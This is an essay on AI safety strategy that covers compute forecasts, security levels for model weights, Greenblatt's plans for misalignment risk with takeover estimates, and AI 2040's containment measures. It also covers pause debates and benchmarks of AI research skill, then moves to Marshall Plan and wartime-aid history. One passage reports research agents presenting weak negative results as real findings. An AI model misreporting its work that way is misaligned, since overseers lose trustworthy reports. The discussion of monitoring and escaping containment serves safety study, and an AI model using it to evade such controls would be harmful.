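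Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast by 2033 and about 600 times (5⁴) as fast by 2040. One that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

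A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that compute is not the only input, and that some steps take a fixed amount of time. If five weeks of the original year were waiting time that extra chips can't shorten, the explosion would take about seven weeks in 2033 and just over five in 2040. That is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figures, but seven weeks is still frighteningly short.

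Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's compute if the other broke their agreement. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms.

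Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and respond within days. The greater worry is that it would choose not to respond, because responding would destroy both countries' data centres, and probably most of their factories and robots. The cheater might also have copied its weights elsewhere before the response. Davidson notes that nuclear deterrence works because each side refrains from attacking, whereas this scheme requires the victim to attack and accept huge losses.

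Davidson tentatively prefers to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, but is unsure whether this is the safer option. The world could add chips later if that turned out to be safer, whereas governments would be very reluctant to destroy existing data centres. However, software advances leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and they may lead to models whose reasoning people can't read. Either way, a pause does not remove the need for security, because under Plan A a theft in 2040 would be more dangerous than one in 2030.

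### What must come first, and what can run alongside

Security has to come before a step if a failure cannot be undone and the protection cannot be added in time. On that test, the requirements differ from step to step:

| Step | Security needed first | Work that can continue meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can hack or escape | An isolated network that someone has checked, and live monitoring | Harmless tests, theory, research on small models |
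| Training a more capable model | All of SL3, checked by outsiders | Alignment research on existing models, hiring, repair of software flaws |
| Using a model that can automate AI research | SL4 at least, and SL5 if a leading state is likely to make theft a top priority | Government work on deterrence, staff vetting and sharing intelligence |

The requirement in the middle row is demanding for OpenAI and Anthropic, which may not fully meet SL3 now, but much of the work takes months rather than years. The last row is harder. RAND normally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, but it makes an exception for those that must climb several levels within a few years. These companies should start the slowest measures from the higher levels immediately, alongside the easier ones. For example, they probably need to talk to chipmakers before they complete SL3.

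Companies cannot do all of this alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank possible measures by importance. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, and systems for sharing information about threats came second. Neither has to wait for new chips. (Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security tests, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from its advice.)

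Someone also has to judge whether a developer has passed a gate. Lifland expects disputes about whether a model is safe enough to train or release, because the science of risk assessment is still so weak, and the AI Futures Project prefers caps on research compute. Security is probably easier to judge than alignment, since a government can hire skilled attackers to try to reach the weights. The developer has clearly failed if they succeed, but even if they don't, a foreign intelligence service with more time and money might still get in.

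If a model that can automate research arrives before SL5 is ready, its developer could still keep it off the internet. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a model to earn its developer more by doing research internally than by serving customers, so isolation would cost less than it does today. The developer could keep selling weaker models, though it would give up some revenue, and most outside researchers would lose the chance to study the model that worries them most. But the developer would not have to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state, which RAND considered infeasible.

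## Should safety research be done now or left until AI can do most of it?

Even a developer with excellent security may not know how to align its models, and people disagree about when to do the research needed to find out. One strategy is to do as much as possible now, because knowledge accumulates and good researchers take years to train. The other is to save effort, and any lead over rivals, for when AI systems can do most of the research.

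Gan's model supports doing safety research now, because safety spending in the model does the most good early. The main argument for waiting is that AI could make the research cheaper. Suppose a problem would take ten researchers a year to solve today and cost $3 million. If AI could solve it in 2028 for $30,000, a funder who waited could pay for 100 such problems with the same money. But waiting is a mistake if developers need the answer before 2028, or if AI turns out to be bad at that kind of problem.

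A programme doesn't have to use researchers' time and a developer's lead over its competitors at the same moment, because only slowing down uses up the lead. For example, a non-profit can study deception today without reducing any developer's lead.

### Five plans for five amounts of political will

How much work a developer can leave until later depends on how long it will be able to slow down. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five situations, from the most political will to the least:

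| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort during a lead that the government secures |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | The company spends its lead on alignment, then quickly hands the work over to AI, perhaps by crude methods |
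| D | A small team inside a company | Little, and with limited compute | The team gets what safety research it can out of the models and prepares a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | The priority is to create more political will |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, but few people would dispute that the risk is higher under Plan E.

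Greenblatt nevertheless recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, because a plan's value also depends on how likely it is to happen. If some work would cut the risk by five percentage points under Plan A, and governments have a 20% chance of adopting that plan, the expected gain is one point. The same reduction under Plan D has an expected gain of two points if that situation has a 40% chance of arising. Much of the work for Plans C and D has to happen inside AI companies, so he stresses the role of their staff and leaders.

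### The order of steps in AI 2040: Plan A

Greenblatt also helped to write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which works out a version of Plan A year by year. (Its other letters have partly different meanings. Plan B there is sabotage of China's AI, according to a summary by the website Timewell.) The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the order of steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*:

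1. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones.
2. They move the chips into data centres that each side's inspectors can audit. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.
3. From the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a shared ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
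4. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant people.
5. Huge numbers of these AI systems work on alignment. They start by making themselves trustworthy enough to do the rest of the research.
6. Around 2040, once people are very confident in the result, governments give aligned AI the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes only after that.

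The plan therefore puts verification and security in place before the most capable models are built and leaves most of the alignment research until afterwards. The fourth step does not rely on trusting the AI. Connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying the weights would take decades, guards search everyone who enters or leaves, and AI systems from other companies and countries monitor for suspicious behaviour. Alexander accepts that these measures would not contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan stops short of building one.

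Alexander expects waiting to yield tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work, whereas about 600 people do technical safety research today. But even this plan allows only limited time. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous. Agreements also break down, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

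### Spending a lead at the last moment

Without an agreement, the only time available is whatever lead the most careful companies have. Alexander wants them to save that lead for the end. In *Against SURA* he argues against the idea that they should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", whatever their rivals do. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. In this debate "Plan C" covers everything short of a global pause. Under it, careful companies would stay ahead of the others, stop together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, put all their effort into alignment, and release the result shortly before a careless rival catches up.

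A company may get more safety research out of a pause by waiting until AI can do most of the work. If it has a six-month lead and AI eventually makes alignment research ten times as fast, pausing later would yield the equivalent of 60 months of research at today's pace, compared with six months if it paused now. Even if there were only a 10% chance that the company would still have its lead and use it to pause, waiting would yield as much research on average as pausing now. A company that stops for good today also leaves the most dangerous stage to whichever developers care least about safety.

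In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the plan conflicts with Alexander's own ethics. Alexander used to argue that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as evidence and debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin says that racing to build powerful AI first is a method of the second kind, because every developer can call itself the careful one and people who simply want America to dominate China can follow the same plan.

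Speeding up to stay ahead of a less safe company can fail if that company reasons the same way. Suppose two companies would each reach superintelligence in 36 months, and each considers itself the safer one. If both speed up and finish in 30 months, neither gains a lead and both lose six months of safety research.

In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander accepts that the careful companies may fail to agree on a pause, but he doesn't think this would oblige the better side to surrender. He supports a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons, for example, but wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. Pace answers with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow the Mexican government before the drug cartels can and restore democracy afterwards, a plan few governments would reward for its good intentions.

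Pace's comparison is closer in one important respect. A country can usually keep nuclear weapons without blowing itself up, but even a careful company could lose control of a superintelligence. Racing is therefore worth the danger only if care greatly improves the odds. Alexander thinks it does. He puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a really good version of Plan C at least a 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6–12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes their exchange and rejects most of Alexander's essay, but agrees that people should prepare for Plan C while campaigning for a global pause.

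The choice is also less all-or-nothing than *Against SURA* suggests. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) proposes that a company stop capability research on its own terms, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume the research if nobody follows. The company would then lose part of its lead instead of all of it. Irving concedes that in any conditional pause the company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing. Anthropic's six-week delay avoided that problem because its end depended on Anthropic's own standards.

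Under a plan to stop at the last moment, a company would have to stop when its model is most valuable and its rivals are closest. The AI Futures Project expects the winner of a race to have only a small lead and not to slow down alone. OpenAI's failure to give its safety team the compute it had promised is another reason to doubt that a company would stop. If a company has already paused once, even briefly, that is better evidence that it would pause again than a promise would be.

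### Can AI do the research?

Saving the lead for later makes sense only if AI can do alignment research by then. The evidence from 2026 is encouraging for work that can be scored quickly and objectively, but discouraging for most other work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments, using eight new AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second model wrote and ran the code in every run. This separated research judgement from programming skill. Each run could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

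Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best experts, so it could reach in about 17 hours a result that took an expert 40 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1, the experts' level. A run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

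Another measure in the study, the models' final scores relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are getting faster at reaching a result that a good researcher could reach, but their ability to go further, which matters more for unsolved problems in alignment, is growing much more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, which favours AI.

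In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI credits, chips for experiments and full internet access. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents chose sensible directions but tested them on small hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. In both projects, the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their credits unspent. AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded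 by adding caveats instead of redesigning their studies.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which is older than the best model in *TasteVal*. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

### Which safety tasks have checkable answers?

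Safety research includes both kinds of work:

| Task | How could someone check the answer? |
|---|---|
| Train a strong model using a weaker model's supervision | Measure how well the strong model performs |
| Make a model resist adversarial prompts | Count how many attacks succeed, though new attacks may differ |
| Prove a theorem about a training or oversight method | Run a proof checker, which cannot judge whether the theorem matters |
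| Find out whether a model is deceptive | There is no direct test, because someone has to judge what the model believes and intends |
| Forecast the dangers of future models | Wait until those models exist |
| Choose between research proposals | Compare the choice with those of experienced researchers |

AI agents have already done well at the first of these tasks, improving on a limited human baseline. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the last by showing models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. It included only pairs about which experienced researchers felt confident. Claude Fable 5 agreed with these researchers' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs luck typically moves a score by about five points, so the model may be only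 slightly better than guessing. Experts can agree and still be wrong, but nobody has a better standard for this task.

A larger study had similar results. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from papers available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field, but their concrete approaches were far behind those of the researchers.

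If AI makes half of alignment research ten times as fast but leaves the other half at human speed, the whole becomes only 1.8 times as fast. The company that saves its six-month lead for a late pause then gets 11 months' worth of research from it, instead of the 60 it would get if AI sped up all the research tenfold. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the company keeps its lead and uses it for the pause exceeds 55%, rather than 10%.

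Capability research probably has more tasks whose results can be scored quickly, so AI may speed it up sooner than alignment research. In that case, alignment research will fall further behind if it waits for help from AI. Mowshowitz, in *The Curve Bends You*, adds that alignment is among the hardest things for an AI to get right, even when it is trying to do it well, and that each generation of AI may amplify the previous one's mistakes. People would have to notice those mistakes, which takes judgement that researchers develop over years. Training researchers now is therefore useful even if AI does most of the work later.

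### Automating theory now

Resolution proposes starting "semiautomated" research, in which people and AI work on alignment theory together, so that the field doesn't have to choose between human research now and AI research later. It argues that frontier models can already make real progress in alignment theory, and that theory offers more ways to tell whether an answer is right than experiments that only try to raise a score. For instance, a proof checker can definitively show whether a proof is valid, in a subject where experts often disagree.

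The claim about ability is easy to accept now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Buterin uses to show how far AI has come since 2024. But mathematicians had already stated that problem exactly, while alignment researchers still have to decide what to prove, and a correct theorem about an idealised network may not apply to a real one. Resolution can partly address this by running experiments alongside the theory. It also aims to find obstacles that show why alignment is hard. A proof that a popular method cannot work would be worth having well before anyone relies on that method.

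### Two weeks for safety first

Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period that exempts safety researchers, which gives safety work a small head start. The wait restarts with each model, so nobody has to predict when AI will become good enough at research.

In 14 days, an agent could finish two consecutive projects of the length Kirgis and colleagues allowed, and many agents could work in parallel. Together they could run a great many experiments that can be scored quickly. But 14 days is hardly enough time for people to judge open-ended work, and if they can't judge it, the extra output may be of little use.

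The wait is a small burden for Anthropic, partly because its capability researchers can keep using the previous model. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety work, so a method that makes models both safer and more useful might be exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days, which would leave time for 10 to 15 six-day projects in a row, with people checking the results between them. The legal requirement would also apply to Anthropic's American rivals, which can currently use a new model to develop its successor the day they finish training it.

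## What came first in the Marshall Plan, aid or security?

The case for making AI developers wait, whether for better security or for better AI, rests mostly on forecasts and models, but older programmes have a track record. The best known is the Marshall Plan, the American programme that helped western Europe recover from the Second World War. Between April 1948 and June 1952 the United States gave 16 countries about $13.3 billion, worth $143 billion in 2017 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan* (2018). In this section, "security" means public security, not the protection of model weights.

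### How the plan worked

Secretary of State George Marshall offered the aid in a speech in June 1947. He gave no details and asked the Europeans to agree on a programme among themselves. Sixteen governments met in Paris in July, and by September they had written a four-year plan and asked for $19 billion. American officials worried that they would just get a list of what each country wanted, so the State Department said it would accept the plan only if the governments committed themselves to production programmes, stable currencies, lower trade barriers and a permanent joint organisation. The governments agreed to these terms before Congress had voted on the programme.

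The Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), a new American agency, approved the spending. Its head was Paul Hoffman, a Republican who had run the car maker Studebaker. Congress kept the agency separate from the State Department, partly to free it from ordinary government rules and partly because the Republican majority distrusted a department run by Democrats. The ECA had 600 people in a Paris office and a mission in each country.

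The recipients had their own body, the Organisation for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC). Each government sent it a programme every year, and the OEEC recommended to the ECA how to divide the aid. The total shrank each year, so the governments quarrelled, but they eventually settled on a formula. An extra dollar for one country came out of another's share, so governments had good reason to check each other's claims for exaggerations that a distant donor might well miss.

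Congress expected the plan to last a little over four years but voted the money one year at a time. The Marshall Foundation's *Summary of Legislation Foreign Assistance Act 1948* (1948) explains that the first authorisation covered only twelve months so that later Congresses could decide whether to continue. The ECA had $6.2 billion for its first 15 months, $4.1 billion for the next year and $2.3 billion for the year after that. The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* (1948) also made continued aid depend on continued cooperation among the recipients. The ECA seldom used this power, though it threatened to cut off Italy and, in April 1950, withheld aid from Greece until the government acted.

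More than 90% of the aid came as grants, mostly to buy goods. Europe needed American food, fuel and machinery but earned too few dollars to pay for them. A typical purchase worked roughly like this:

1. A French manufacturer orders an American machine for $10,000.
2. The ECA pays the American seller in dollars.
3. The manufacturer pays the same value in francs, which the French government puts into a special account, the counterpart fund.
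4. The government spends the francs on something useful to France, such as a power station, once the ECA has approved the project.

One grant eased two shortages, since the dollars paid for the import and the francs paid French builders. But the machine was the only new resource to enter France, so adding the counterpart funds to the $13.3 billion counts the same aid twice.

By the end of 1951 the recipients had put about $8.6 billion worth of their own currencies into these funds. They used roughly $4.8 billion for investment, of which 39% went to utilities, transport and communications, 16% to manufacturing, 14% to agriculture and 12% to cheap housing. They used another $2 billion to pay off public debt. Britain chose to repay debt because spending the money would have pushed up prices. The ECA had a lot of influence over governments that wanted to invest the money, but very little over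 those that wanted to repay debt.

Britain received about a quarter of the aid that went to individual countries, France 21%, Italy 12% and West Germany 11%. At first about half of all aid bought food, animal feed, fertiliser and fuel. Within about a year that share had fallen to 27%, while raw materials and machinery had risen from 20% to about half. The ECA spent less than 0.5% on technical assistance, which brought more than 6,000 European managers, technicians and workers to the United States to study how American factories worked.

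### The order of events

| Date | Economic aid | Public security |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Relief and loans begin, about $11 billion by the end of 1947 | The war ends; American, British and French troops occupy western Germany |
| May 1947 | | Congress approves aid to Greece and Turkey, much of it military |
| December 1947 | $522 million of emergency aid for France, Italy and Austria | |
| April 1948 | Economic Cooperation Act | |
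| April 1949 | | North Atlantic Treaty, the basis of NATO |
| October 1949 | | Mutual Defense Assistance Act |
| June 1950 | | The Korean War begins |
| September 1950 | The ECA tells recipients that a growing share of aid will go to rearmament | |
| October 1951 | Mutual Security Act, which combines economic and military aid | Same act |

The U.S. Congress' stated priorities and the timing of the funding both support the view that recovery came first. In the *Mutual Defense Assistance Act of 1949*, a law about weapons, Congress declared that economic recovery "must be given clear priority". Of the $12.5 billion that the ECA had for Europe up to June 1951, about half was available by June 1949, before Congress passed the arms programme for the treaty countries. About 82% was available by the end of June 1950, less than a week after the Korean War began.

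Congress was also much more cautious with the arms than with the food. It allowed up to $500 million in cash and another $500 million in contracts for members of the new alliance, but only $100 million could be spent immediately. The other $900 million could be spent only after President Truman approved a joint defence plan drawn up with the allies. This condition was meant to stop each ally from building a separate army that did not fit with the rest.

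Describing the Marshall Plan as "recovery first" leaves out the security that already existed. The fighting had stopped almost everywhere by 1945, and foreign troops were still in western Germany when the aid arrived. The 1948 act included a special clause for the occupation zones. An engineer repairing a railway in the Ruhr did not have to worry about armed groups attacking it. The sequence is therefore little guide to countries at war, where aid workers have no such protection.

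Greece was the main exception. It was in the middle of a civil war when American military aid began in 1947, a year before the recovery money. In a June 1950 message to Congress (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said this aid had ended the guerrilla war and "paved the way toward political stability and economic progress". He was asking for more military aid at the time, so he had reason to praise it. Still, it is hard to see how Greece could have rebuilt its villages while guerrillas were fighting over them. Greece also took part in the Marshall Plan from the start, so the two kinds of aid overlapped.

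"Security first" has the opposite problem, because security may have been necessary for recovery but was not enough. By 1947, western Germany had been under military occupation for two years, yet its industrial output was only 34% of the 1938 level. Soldiers could keep order, but factories suffered from disorganisation, rationing and price controls that gave them little reason to produce.

The United States also began sending aid before Europe could defend itself. When Truman signed the act in April 1948, there was no North Atlantic Treaty and the Soviet Union had just backed a coup in Czechoslovakia. American leaders feared that hungry voters in France and Italy would put communists in power, so they saw economic aid as a way to make Europe secure. Truman called the act a measure for "reconstruction, stability, and peace", according to the Truman Library Institute's *From the Desk of Harry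 S. Truman* (2017). If the United States had insisted on full military security before sending any food, it might have lost those countries to communism.

Truman later emphasised that recovery also depended on security. In a July 1949 message, he urged Congress to send arms promptly so that Europe would not lose its "momentum" towards recovery (Truman Library, 1949). In a statement that October, he said that economic efforts could not succeed if "overshadowed by the fear of aggression" (Truman Library, 1949). Hoffman thought the Marshall Plan had made NATO possible. Both men had programmes to defend, but they could both be right, because a business owner who expects an invasion won't build a factory and a government that cannot feed its people won't pay for an army.

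The priorities changed after North Korea invaded the South. In the Mutual Security Act, the U.S. Congress authorised up to $1.022 billion of economic aid for Europe, but this now included help for "European military production". Recipients also had to use at least $500 million worth of counterpart funds for military purposes. A committee report to Congress on the bill, which also covered other parts of the world, proposed $6.0 billion for military equipment, about four times the $1.5 billion for economic and technical aid, though the final sums were different. One Senate staff member complained that the plan could no longer achieve what its founders had intended.

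In most of western Europe, the fighting ended first, then came recovery aid, then an alliance, and finally large-scale rearmament. This is evidence that the order could work, but not that it was the best one. Nobody knows how Europe would have done if NATO had been formed in 1947, or if the Soviet Union had attacked in 1948, when the new power stations were undefended.

### Did the aid cause the recovery?

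By the end of 1951 Europe's industrial production was 35% above its 1938 level, against a target of 30%. Farm output was up 11%, short of the 15% target. Total output had grown by about a third in four years. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the recovery was due to the aid.

Crafts (2011) describes how views of the Marshall Plan changed. Early accounts described it as a massive success. In 1984 the historian Alan Milward argued that the aid had only a small direct effect on growth and that the United States had been unable to rebuild Europe to its own design. Barry Eichengreen and several co-authors replied in the early 1990s that the plan's main contribution was helping governments stabilise their finances.

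The aid's direct effect on growth was probably small. According to critics cited by the Congressional Research Service, the aid never exceeded 5% of the recipients' national output. Suppose a country received the full 5% every year for four years and invested all of it, and that every $100 invested raised yearly output by $10. After four years, its output would be roughly 2% higher than without the aid. Even with twice that return, the gain would be roughly 4%, a small part of the growth that took place.

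The Congressional Research Service takes a more favourable view, attributing Europe's high investment, about 20% of output, largely to American aid because Europeans were saving almost nothing in 1948. But the aid was worth at most 5% of output, so it could have paid for no more than a quarter of that investment. Most of the rest must have come from Europeans, whose savings presumably recovered as their incomes did.

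The calculation could still miss the effect of bottlenecks. A textile mill with no cotton produces nothing, however many workers and looms it has. If $1 million of imported cotton lets the mill make $4 million of cloth, the return is far higher than 10%. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* cites research by Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim which found that raw materials bought under the plan sped up the recovery of West German manufacturing. Eichengreen and Marc Uzan accepted that such bottlenecks might have mattered, but estimated that most of the effects were temporary, and even the size of those effects is doubtful. The mill would probably have found cotton elsewhere a year or two later, but that was a long wait for a government that might lose the next election.

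J. Bradford De Long and Eichengreen put more weight on the conditions attached to the aid. They called the plan history's most successful structural adjustment programme, meaning aid that a country gets in return for economic reforms. Balancing a budget or lifting price controls usually hurts somebody, and voters tend to punish the government responsible. American grants let a government make the same reforms with fewer cuts to food and wages, and on De Long and Eichengreen's account this mattered more than what the money bought.

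Milward's doubts apply here as well, because if the aid was small next to a country's own resources, so was the threat to withdraw it. The ECA could do little to make governments give up control of their exchange rates, for example. It had more success where it controlled the counterpart funds or where somebody in the government already wanted the reform. In France, the planner Jean Monnet had his own modernisation programme, and some historians think it could not have succeeded without American money. Perhaps conditions worked best as support for local reformers, which would explain why a modest sum could matter much more in some countries than in others.

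Statistics have not settled the matter. One study found only a weak positive link between the aid a country received, relative to its output, and how fast it grew. But the aid partly followed need. If the countries in the worst trouble got the most money, one would expect a weak link even if the aid worked well.

Before the Marshall Plan, from July 1945 to December 1947, the United States provided about $11 billion in relief. This was nearly as much as the plan provided, and in less time, but it did little to solve Europe's problems. The Congressional Research Service attributes the plan's greater success to planning and clear economic goals. That is probably part of the explanation, but the relief also went to a continent with wrecked railways and millions of refugees. Some of the plan's success may have depended on repairs that the relief had paid for.

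All sides can agree that the recipient countries already had engineers, managers, skilled workers, banks and working civil services. Most had been industrial for generations, and they mainly lacked capital. They had a high capacity to absorb aid because new machines could go to people who knew how to use them.

### What an "AI Marshall Plan" could copy

Politicians and campaigners have proposed Marshall Plans for eastern Europe, the environment, refugees, American cities and countries hit by Ebola. Most wanted to match the original's success or size and took little interest in how it worked. The American Interest (2018) quotes a newspaper reporter who explained in 1999 that the name turns a "handout" into a "noble effort".

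OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain* summarises a column that calls for an AI Marshall Plan. The column's first proposal is a "super-alliance" of countries that would follow American rules on AI, help secure supplies such as rare earth minerals, and align against China. This proposal resembles NATO more than the ECA. It treats China as an opponent from the start, whereas Marshall's offer did not exclude the Soviet Union, which took part in early talks and then refused to join.

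The OEEC is the part of the Marshall Plan that a coordinated research programme could learn most from. A funder with a fixed amount of compute could ask ten research groups to submit a joint request and defend their shares to one another. The groups would quickly notice if four of them were planning the same experiment. But theories are harder to compare than the coal and steel that OEEC governments could count, and nine groups that share an approach might vote to deny the tenth the compute it needs.

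Counterpart funds depended on the recipient having resources of its own. France was short of dollars but could raise francs. Similarly, a university may be short of chips but have staff, students and buildings. A funder that gives a university £1 million of compute could ask it to spend £1 million on researchers' time for safety projects that the funder approves. This would not suit a new non-profit, which has no such resources to contribute. ARIA's requirement that applicants for its largest award bring money from other funders was harder to meet, because such applicants were likely to lack outside money.

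Congress voted on Marshall Plan funding every year, so it could stop paying if the recipients stopped cooperating. This was workable for the Economic Cooperation Administration because it mostly bought goods. A research group mostly hires people, so it would make more sense to promise salaries for several years and review the compute budget annually.

The study visits cost very little and would be easy to copy. Outside researchers could spend a few months inside a frontier developer, learning methods that nobody has written down. The developer would have to vet the researchers carefully and keep most of them away from its model weights.

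The largest difference is in capacity, since Europe in 1948 had the people but lacked the money, while AI safety is closer to having the money but lacking the people. University departments that already have teams are the nearest match to the countries Marshall helped. AI safety also has no measure equivalent to steel output, which the Europeans planned to raise to 55 million tons a year and raised to 60 million. A funder can count papers and researchers, but neither figure shows whether an advanced AI system would be safe.

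The plan's sequence does not transfer to model security either. A thief can copy a model's weights in hours and may leave no sign, whereas nobody can copy a power station, and an army that seizes one is easy to see. A developer therefore cannot build first and arrange the defence a year later, as the United States did in Europe. That order does look reasonable for training researchers while stronger defences are still on the way, because having more people work on theory or small models creates little that is dangerous to steal.

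Even the ECA had some security rules for its own staff. Under the 1948 act, no American could work for it abroad for more than three months until the FBI had investigated their loyalty. New employees could therefore start before the check was finished, which was sensible for work such as arranging wheat shipments. A frontier AI developer would have to finish the check before giving anyone access to its model weights.

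## What happens when aid arrives before security or local capacity?

Marshall Plan aid went mostly to countries that already had peace, engineers and working ministries. Donors have since spent heavily in places without them, and economists have measured some of the results. In these studies "security" still means public security, usually measured by the number of attacks or casualties.

Much wartime aid is meant to win "hearts and minds". A village that gets a road or a clinic from the government should be less willing to feed, hide or join the rebels. But rebels may anticipate this and attack the project.

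### Small projects in Iraq

The United States spent at least $29 billion rebuilding Iraq between March 2003 and the end of 2007. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) focuses on the roughly $3 billion of American reconstruction money that military commanders spent on local projects. The average project cost $104,000 and took about three months.

In their theory, neighbours often know who is planting bombs, and American troops could stop almost any attack they knew about in advance. Neighbours who expect to lose a new clinic if the rebels take over have a reason to tell the troops what they know.

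Commanders spent most where violence was worst, so a simple comparison of aid and attacks across districts would be misleading. Berman and his co-authors therefore looked at changes within each of Iraq's 104 districts from one half-year to the next, and allowed for existing trends in violence. From 2007 on, each extra dollar per resident meant 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people in a half-year, compared with an average of 58.6 attacks over the whole war. Between 2004 and 2006 the spending had no measurable effect.

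In 2007 the Americans sent more troops and changed their tactics. Soldiers moved out of large bases into small outposts, patrolled on foot and dealt more with local leaders. Berman and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the tactics, because it holds even when they exclude Baghdad, where most of the extra troops went. Projects of up to $50,000 prevented six or seven times as many attacks per dollar as larger ones. Reconstruction spending outside the commanders' programme was more than six times as large but did not reduce violence.

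A follow-up, Berman, Felter and colleagues (2013), in *Modest, Secure, and Informed*, tested whether small projects worked better with soldiers or development experts nearby. Their estimates imply the following:

| Situation in the district | Attacks prevented per 100,000 people by each extra dollar per head |
|---|---|
| No combat battalions | 1.5 (could be zero) |
| Four combat battalions | About 6 |
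| No expert reconstruction team | 3.6 |
| Expert reconstruction team | About 10 |

Aid and security therefore made each other more useful. Aid without troops did little, but commanders could start spending in a district before they had finished securing it.

The money was not assigned at random, so some other change in the districts could explain part of the result. The proposed explanation also has weaker support than the result itself. If neighbours share information in order to keep a clinic, someone has to be willing to take it away. Zürcher (2020), in *The impact of development aid on organised violence*, cites interviews with 44 soldiers and civilians who had worked on aid projects in fragile states. None of them identified a project that a donor had withdrawn.

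### Attacks before the money came

In the Philippines, aid had the opposite effect. KALAHI-CIDSS, a $180 million anti-poverty programme funded by the World Bank, gave an average municipality about $150,000 at a time, roughly 15% of its yearly budget. Villagers proposed the projects and their elected representatives chose among them.

Only the poorest quarter of municipalities in each participating province qualified for the programme. In a province with 40 municipalities, the tenth poorest was eligible and the eleventh was not, although the two were almost equally poor. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Felter and Johnston, 2012) compares municipalities just on either side of this line. If violence differs sharply between them, the programme is the likely cause.

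Municipalities that barely qualified for aid suffered 0.07 to 0.11 more casualties a month than those that barely missed out. The average was 0.078 a month. If the effect was the same in all 184 municipalities that received aid, the programme caused between 470 and 720 casualties in three years.

Most of these came in the six months before the programme formally began, when officials were explaining it to residents but had not yet paid out any money. Insurgents started most of the incidents, and government forces suffered most of the losses. Communist rebels attacked more often in eligible municipalities, but criminal gangs did not.

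This pattern suggests that the rebels were trying to sabotage the programme. If they had wanted the money, they would have done better to wait for it, although an early attack could also make a later demand for payment more believable. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014), the published version, also favours sabotage as the explanation. Violence may sometimes have kept the programme out, since several municipalities turned it down and the agency dropped others because it feared for its staff.

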